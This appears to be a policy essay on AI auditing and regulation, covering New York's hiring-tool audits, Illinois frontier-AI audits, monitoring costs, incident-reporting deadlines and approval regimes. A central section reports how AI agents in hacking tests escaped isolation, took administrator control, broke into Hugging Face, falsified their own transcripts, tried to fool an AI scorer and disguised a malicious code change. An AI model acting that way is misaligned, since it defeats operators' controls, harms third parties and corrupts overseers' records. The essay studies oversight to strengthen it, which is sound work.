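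The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or less than 5%, and candidate notices from 13. The missing reports and notices may not be violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The recruiter who let a system rank 200 CVs and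 opened only a handful of the low-ranked ones could say that she still made the choice herself.

An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has interpreted the definition to exempt its tool, or is breaking the law. Requiring employers to register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, would help outsiders tell these cases apart. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where roughly 30% of the plants that seemed eligible filed no audit in each year of the experiment, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

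Even the published audits are hard to use. Metaxa (2025) tried to analyse all 116 that were public by early November 2024, and describes extensive difficulties in finding and archiving them and extracting the numbers. A standard file format and a central archive would have prevented many of these difficulties for very little money.

The city's enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. According to DLA Piper, the department had checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had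 broken the law.

The department mainly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls were misdirected and never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

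The Comptroller's 17 cases are potential violations that nobody has proved in court. Still, another public body read the same documents and found only one, so back-checks are as useful for testing regulators as for testing auditors.

### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

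The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must know the field or employ people who do. She has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require her to read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. Her report must describe her methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found that signing improved results.

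These rules would have changed little in Gujarat, because they stop a developer from paying extra for a favorable report but not from hiring a different reviewer the next year. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure in today's voluntary evaluations, where an evaluator that publishes findings that embarrass the developer may not get access to the next model.

The auditor also judges the developer largely against rules that the developer wrote. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework that states which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them, and the auditor must check whether the developer followed it. A developer could therefore pass its audits by promising very little. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about their safeguards.

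The Act's audit clause refers only to "this Section", which deals with the framework, transparency reports and internal use, so it is narrower than the audit of compliance with the Act's obligations that Levi and colleagues describe. The duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor could apparently give a clean report to a developer that had taken a month to disclose an incident. The clause gives the auditor a right to "materials" but doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models with the filters off. A developer could provide for a second-level audit under this law, but could also argue that it requires little more than a review of documents.

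The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. Its drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit clause gives officials no right to demand one. California's plan for the state to receive unredacted findings would avoid this problem.

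A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first maximum is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost. Both penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is the embarrassment of breaking the law.

Illinois law already provides part of what the state would need to copy the Gujarat reform. It lets the emergency management agency charge large developers a fee, split proportionally among them, to cover the cost of running the scheme. An amendment could let the agency pay auditors from the same fee and assign one to each developer at random from a qualified list. Six audits at $1 million each, plus 20% for back-checks, would cost $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that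 is 0.24% of revenue.

Brundage and colleagues list a levy, a fund run by the regulator, fees from business customers, and payment by insurers as ways to pay auditors, without endorsing any one of them. They want auditors to be less directly dependent on the companies they audit by the end of 2026. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit has no direct financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so regulators would still need to pay for the part of the audit that covers the largest risks.

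### Licensed auditors

Several American bills focus on who may act as an auditor. The House's FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, would make AI auditors enrol in a public register before carrying out audits that state law requires.

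Licensing keeps out people who know nothing about AI, and the threat of losing a licence discourages auditors from filing false reports, but it is not enough to make them honest. The regulator could revoke the certificate of every auditor in the Gujarat study, yet 29% of audits under the old rules contained false reports of compliance. If developers can choose and pay their own verifier from the licensed list, a lenient verifier will win customers until somebody catches it.

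The legal defence in SB 813 would have made this worse, because it would have raised the value of a certificate without making a false one easier to detect. A developer that might save $50 million in court has a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. Any bill that rewards certification should therefore assign the verifier, pay it from a common fund and have someone else repeat part of its work. A register like AB 1405's would help with the repeat checks, since a regulator could see all of an auditor's clients together and notice if the auditor never failed any of them.

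### The Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Since the Accord has no legal force, nobody can make a company replace a weak auditor or pay the auditor through a neutral fund. In practice the company chooses and pays the auditor, unless it agrees to something stricter.

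Embedded evaluators would work inside a laboratory for months instead of visiting once a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to hosting some. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

Someone who is in the building every day can learn things that nobody writes down. She can watch a release meeting and compare the discussion with the minutes. She may hear about a waiver before the manager has come up with a justification for it, and she could examine a model while staff are using it internally.

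Working closely with a company can also make a reviewer less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives did make auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not hold for an evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers for a year. Regular rotation would help, as would having an employer outside the company decide her pay and next posting.

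Because the pledges are voluntary, each laboratory can also choose its evaluators and decide when to end their access. The pledges would be worth much more if each laboratory published its contract with the evaluators and gave them the right to report directly to a regulator, including on the day it ended their access.

### Whether there are enough auditors

A common objection to compulsory audits is that very few people can do them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has about 15 to 20.

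How serious this is depends on the number and depth of the audits. Suppose a second-level audit takes ten people six months. Auditing six developers once a year would then take 30 person-years, or a tenth of the time of a workforce of 300. That is manageable, even allowing for the other work these people do. If each developer instead had a permanent team of 40, the six teams would take 240 people, leaving only 60 for all other evaluations. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect that auditors could soon cover the industry broadly at the lower levels, but could not meet demand if every developer needed audits at the highest ones.

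Employers use thousands of hiring tools, but many more people can audit these for bias, because the work mostly takes statistics and access to the right data. The shortage of qualified auditors is a reason to match the depth of an audit to the risk, but it hardly justifies exempting the largest developers. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise independent external evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators, so they could use the shortage as an excuse.

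Avoiding conflicts of interest may be harder than finding experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and former employees of private companies can't always sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question instead of waiting through a long cooling-off period.

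The small number of clients causes a similar problem for audit firms. In other industries, a firm's independence comes into question once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% from each. It would need other business or a higher limit, unless its fees came from a common fund.

The people proposing these rules have interests of their own. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Miles Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably carry out some of the audits, and two work for an AI insurance company. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but a legislature should get advice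 from someone else on how much auditing is enough.

An audit standards board could oversee the people who audit AI systems. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That board decides which firms may audit those companies, investigates bad work and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards.

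The Illinois law shows why a board is necessary. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has few standards that everyone accepts. Evaluators have begun to write their own. In December 2025, METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. An early one, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators know best what a good test looks like, but they shouldn't be the only people who decide whether their own work is good enough.

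Congress's 2002 law didn't require companies to change their auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had testified in favour of it. Listed companies kept choosing and paying their auditors under the new board's supervision. An AI board could start with more power by assigning the auditors itself.

The board should repeat some of the auditor's work. If it only reads finished reports, it may do no better than the New York department that read 32 reports and found one problem. It needs the auditor's notes and test results, and permission to rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model. Illinois would have to change its law to allow this, because developers there can stop auditors from copying or keeping anything. The developer could still hold the working papers on its own premises, sealed so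 that only the auditor and the board can open them.

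## Carrying out a review and reconstructing an incident

An auditor who is paid by a neutral party and has access to the secure room still has to decide what to read first. Routine reviews and incident reconstructions share most of their steps, but in a routine review she starts with a question and looks for problems, while after an incident she starts with the harm and works back to its causes.

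### A routine review

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the ambulance service on 1 April, when nobody has yet complained about the March change. She first writes down a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether the system ranked callers with strong accents lower during March than other callers with the same symptoms. "Is the system fair?" would be too broad. She also decides in advance what counts as a failure, for example an average gap of more than two places in the queue. If she set the limit after seeing the results, the service could accuse her of choosing one that it was bound to fail.

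Next she stops the service from deleting anything. If it keeps the text of calls for 30 days and she waits a week, she would lose almost all the text from before the change on 10 March, which she needs for comparison. She also takes hashes of the files. Then she tests whether the log is complete, for example by asking about the 250 calls that the telephone company connected but that are missing from the log.

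She draws a sample only after that. If 600 of the 9,600 logged calls came from people with strong accents, a random sample of 400 would contain about 25 of them, too few to measure a gap of two places. It is better for her to draw 200 calls at random from each group. She may also want to hear every call where a dispatcher overrode the ranking, but she has to count those separately because they aren't typical.

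When she finds the gap, she traces it through the audit trail to the engineer's entry of 10 March and checks whether the review due two weeks later took place.

She then sends the service her draft and gives it a fixed time to respond, such as ten working days. The service can correct facts, for example by pointing out that 30 of the low-ranked calls were drills, but she decides the conclusion and publishes any remaining disagreement. Her report gives the question, the limit she set, the records she saw, the records she asked for but didn't get, and the finding.

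Finally, she checks the repair. Replaying the same 400 calls through the restored version would show that the old fault is gone. She should also sample new calls a month later, because a fix can work on the cases an auditor flagged and fail on others.

### Why software has to read the logs first

Four hundred calls are a few days' work. The large service described earlier has 10 million sessions a day, and at five minutes each it would need about 100,000 people to read them all. Software therefore has to pick out the sessions that people look at. Suppose 1,000 of the day's sessions are harmful, and the screening software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

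- true alerts: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- false alerts: 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999
- share of alerts that are real: 900 ÷ 10,899 ≈ 8%

Even with an error rate of 0.1%, false alerts far outnumber real ones because there are 9,999 harmless sessions for every harmful one. If only 100 sessions were harmful, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real.

If each alert took five minutes to review, the service would need about 114 reviewers a day, costing $13 million a year at an assumed $40 an hour. A slower second screen that reads only the alerts could sharply reduce the number of reviewers. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 14 people could review the remaining 810 true and 500 false alerts. But the service would then miss 190 harmful sessions a day instead of 100. These estimates also depend on the two screens making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both run on the same model.

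Measuring what the first screen misses is harder. The 100 missed sessions are spread among almost 10 million that it passed, so an auditor who read 1,000 of the passed sessions at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. She can learn more by planting sessions she knows are harmful. If the screen finds 45 of 50, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%, at least for harms that resemble the ones she planted.

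### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both research organisations.

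On 27 June, well before the break-in, an OpenAI security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders followed up a second alert and discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its contents, tightened the rules and resumed the tests on 7 July.

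The agents set up a new message board the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, and responders began stopping them five and a half hours later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on earlier signs. In June, at least, the screen had worked, but people made the wrong decision. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how important the message board was.

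Identifying the intruder required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

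### What the outside investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with the company on seven questions covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The investigators interviewed nine researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

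The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 150,000 entries from the message board. By the end of the first visit, they had about 280 transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, many of them fragments of files. To test for completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

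The investigators had been working from transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This search missed roughly 70% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board and handed over about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90% of activity on the board.

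The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the computer had run another. At least 7% of the transcripts contain such entries. All the false entries they found were small experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find. Hashes would not have exposed any of them. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

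If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have been based on a small part of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have declined.

Developers have reasons to keep records on their own premises. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an app one of its researchers was running with AI agents had silently stopped checking who was logging in, which let someone steal a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR believes nobody reached sensitive data in its recent security incidents, although some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle.

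### AI systems as log readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, one person would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and about a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. That is about $300 a transcript, which is cheaper than paying a person for 150 hours but far too expensive for screening millions of sessions a day.

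The AI readers made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, one AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

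GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model. The investigators noticed no lying in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected it. The agents had also expected an AI system to read their transcripts when scoring the test and had spent days looking for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had not set up such a reader. An investigator should therefore assume that some text in a log may be written to mislead whatever reads it.

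An AI reader needs the same sort of checks as a screen, including planted cases. The investigators had something close to this by accident, when their search for falsified entries missed some they already knew about, by the agent that founded the message board. An auditor can also require the AI reader to cite the exact line behind each claim, and look up a random sample of those lines herself. A second model, from a different developer, could read the same records so that people can concentrate on where the two disagree. That won't catch errors the models share, so people still need to read some transcripts that neither model flagged. For simple counts, an ordinary text search is cheaper and easier to check than either model.

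### What the investigation settled

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The message count is more reliable because it comes fairly directly from the board, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol produced the figure of 700 by classifying transcripts.

The agents' motives are less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the AI reader tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. Because these tags overlap so much and the investigators had no time to check them carefully, there is good evidence that the agents were interested in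 the scorer but weaker evidence that it was their main interest.

The records give more convincing evidence of what triggered the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat and found one another. The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

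By 19 July, agents had enough control of OpenAI's systems that they could feasibly have altered or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators think tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate, and whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings and help identify changes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation that includes the root causes could take weeks or months.

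OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, except the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had over 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that, while editing, they kept in mind that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, required by law if necessary for sufficiently severe incidents.

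That would fix the main weakness here, which is that the company under investigation set the scope. No American proposal goes quite that far. California's November plan would require the state's emergency services office to investigate after every emergency stop order and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. An incident that the developer contained itself, as OpenAI did in July, would not trigger an investigation. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and want the committee overseeing their internal controls to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors already in place could at least start work sooner after an incident.

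### When the reporting clock starts

Outsiders can investigate an incident only if they know about it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents the day after the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in itself. Notification took much longer in another case. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance system for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery.

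Anthropic had a similar delay. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

Most reporting rules would not have touched that part of the delay, because their deadlines run from the moment the company finds out.

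| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
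| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not yet decided | "Immediately", with no legal deadline |

Small differences in wording can change when a reporting deadline starts to run. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, it also started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. A company can hold that belief for weeks before it formally determines that there was an incident. The EU's high-risk rules limit this kind of delay by requiring a report as soon as the provider establishes that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely, with the 15 days as an outer limit.

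The July incident shows how much the starting point can matter. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, a report would be due on 4 August under a 15-day deadline and on 23 July, 12 days earlier, under a 72-hour deadline. Starting the clock at the 27 June alert would make the report due 23 days earlier under either deadline. A 72-hour report would then have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began.

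That works only if the event is reportable. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that neither the June activity nor the break-in itself qualified.

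Guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October uses a broader definition. According to Hoefer, it covers near-misses as well as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The administrator-level takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July would fit this definition well, but the guidance is voluntary.

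The reporting period should start when a person who has looked at an alert has reasonable grounds to think that a system crossed a boundary. If every automatic alert started it, the large service in the calculation above would have to file nearly 11,000 reports a day, which could overwhelm regulators with false alarms. The regulator and anyone affected could receive a short notice at the start of the period and the full account weeks later.

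Such a rule also needs a deadline for looking at alerts, or a company could delay the start of the rule's time limit by leaving them unread. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule it a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The company believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but its staff got an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

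### Federal proposals

Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* found that no US federal law required AI developers to report safety incidents in autumn 2026. The White House Accord sets no reporting deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump created in October, is not a regulator. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but discussed no new rules at their first official meeting on 15 October. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force is considering compulsory reporting, and Hindustan Times reports that its charter also raises the idea.

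In November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the relief is for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks.

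In the July case, the second policy would protect Hugging Face, while the first might also protect OpenAI. Developers have reason to fear candour because, as Hoefer points out, a frank report of what engineers knew and when is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. But a developer that escapes liability for one incident has less reason to prevent the next. A narrower rule could stop courts from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, but leave the company liable for any harm that other evidence proves.

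## Choosing the form of public approval

Even a prompt incident report reaches officials only after something has gone wrong. Their power to prevent the incident depends on what permission the developer needs beforehand. Lawmakers can choose from five basic forms of public approval.

| Form | Who must act | Who has to prove what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing the developer | The developer applies once, and again at renewal | The developer: that it is competent and secure | An unlicensed developer cannot start; a licensed one can release model after model |
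| Approving each model | The developer applies for every model | The developer: that this model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
| Notification with a waiting period | The developer files a notice and waits | The authority: that it has grounds to object | The developer may release when the period ends |
| Self-certification with audit | The developer declares that it complies | On paper the developer; in practice the auditor or authority, who must find the fault | The model stays on sale |
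| Free release subject to a stop order | The authority | The authority: that the danger is serious enough | The model stays on sale |

The form of approval largely determines who bears the loss when the authority is slow or short of money. Suppose the health regulator responsible for the ambulance service's call-ranking system loses half its staff and opens no files for six months. If the regulator has to approve each model, the vendor loses six months of sales and callers lose whatever good the system would have done. With a 30-day waiting period, the system starts ranking calls on day 31, even though the regulator hasn't reviewed it. With self-certification or a stop order, it starts on day one.

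The form of approval also affects how companies want the authority to be funded. A company that needs the authority's signature wants it to be well staffed, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviewers since 1992. An authority with almost no staff is better for companies that only have to wait 30 days.

Small changes in drafting can turn one form into another. An approval requirement becomes a waiting period if the law treats an application as approved after 60 days without a response. Letting the authority pause a waiting period whenever it wants more information effectively turns it into an approval requirement. The FDA uses both forms for the same drug. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

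A developer's licence can cover matters that a review of one finished model would miss, such as how well the company protects its model weights and what its staff do with unreleased models. It can also apply before the first training run. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, and revoking a licence is so drastic that an authority may hesitate to do it. If hundreds of hospitals use the company's models, for example, revocation would harm them too.

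Self-certification and free release both let a product reach customers before any official has examined it, but self-certification produces a signed declaration. If the declaration is false, the authority can punish the company without having to show that the model is dangerous.

### The European and Chinese regimes

In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in the EU's AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without official approval. It checks its system against the Act's requirements, writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Biometric systems, the eighth area, may need a notified body, which is an outside testing organisation designated by a member state, but their providers can avoid this by following harmonised standards in full. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices goes through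 the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

The ambulance service's system falls in one of the seven self-assessed areas, so it could lawfully start ranking calls without outside testing. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards and order a faulty system off the market. In practice, the EU has chosen self-certification for most high-risk systems, and how often anyone checks will depend on the authorities' budgets. Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish the EU's way of regulating market entry from approval. The EU procedure can't yet be judged by results, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models above the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks but don't have to wait for an answer.

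China's registration system for generative AI is more like approval than the name suggests. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can ask for changes, and in practice companies wait for registration before launching, so the regulator can keep a service off the market by doing nothing.

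A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, sets numerical tests. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and 96% must pass. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

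Those numbers show that a government can process hundreds of applications a year when it uses fixed tests, but not that the tests would stop a catastrophe. The list of 31 risks starts with political content and also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass on all 31 and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

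### What made drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The veto leads the company to test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself. Drug companies also want a good reputation with the people who will judge their next application, because much of their profit comes from new products.

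They then describe the conditions that let this work for medicines. One is an identifiable product, which the law helped create through categories such as the "investigational new drug". Lawmakers could do something similar for AI by defining the regulated unit as one set of weights together with its instructions, tools and filters. That would make the unit easier to identify, but it would not reduce the number of people who can alter it after release.

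Regulators also need to know who the companies are and be able to monitor them. Frontier AI developers are fairly easy to identify because training is so expensive that only a few can afford it, although cheaper methods could change that. Regulators' ability to monitor them is poor. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with American banks, which file hundreds if not thousands of indicators every quarter and were overseen by more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. The UK's AI Security Institute has only about a hundred technical staff.

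Drug regulators usually know what can go wrong, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. Researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage from a new medicine, for example, and can estimate its probability from thousands of patients. With AI, Carpenter and Ezell argue, a reviewer may face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where she can list the possible harms but not their probabilities, or deep ambiguity, where she cannot even complete the list. They recall that supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but never tested for a severe enough fall in house prices. The leaders at OpenAI made a similar mistake when they underestimated the agents' message board.

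Drug regulators normally know about a trial because the company has to register the drug before testing it on people. Even so, the FDA struggles to get tests done once a drug is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for them. An AI regulator should therefore obtain the most important evidence before it gives permission, while the developer still has a reason to cooperate.

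Unapproved medicines are also hard to sell widely because insurers won't pay for them. But a developer can distribute an unapproved AI model without going through an intermediary like a pharmacy, and a developer with its own data centre can train one without any cloud company noticing.

A model that helps someone launch a cyberattack can harm people in countries whose regulators never considered it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. Strict approval in one country only partly protects its residents if another country allows the same model to be released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Companies may move to lenient countries, but this is not inevitable. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and later became more like it.

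Finally, a model can do harm before release, unlike an unsold drug. Requiring approval for public release would not have prevented the July break-in.

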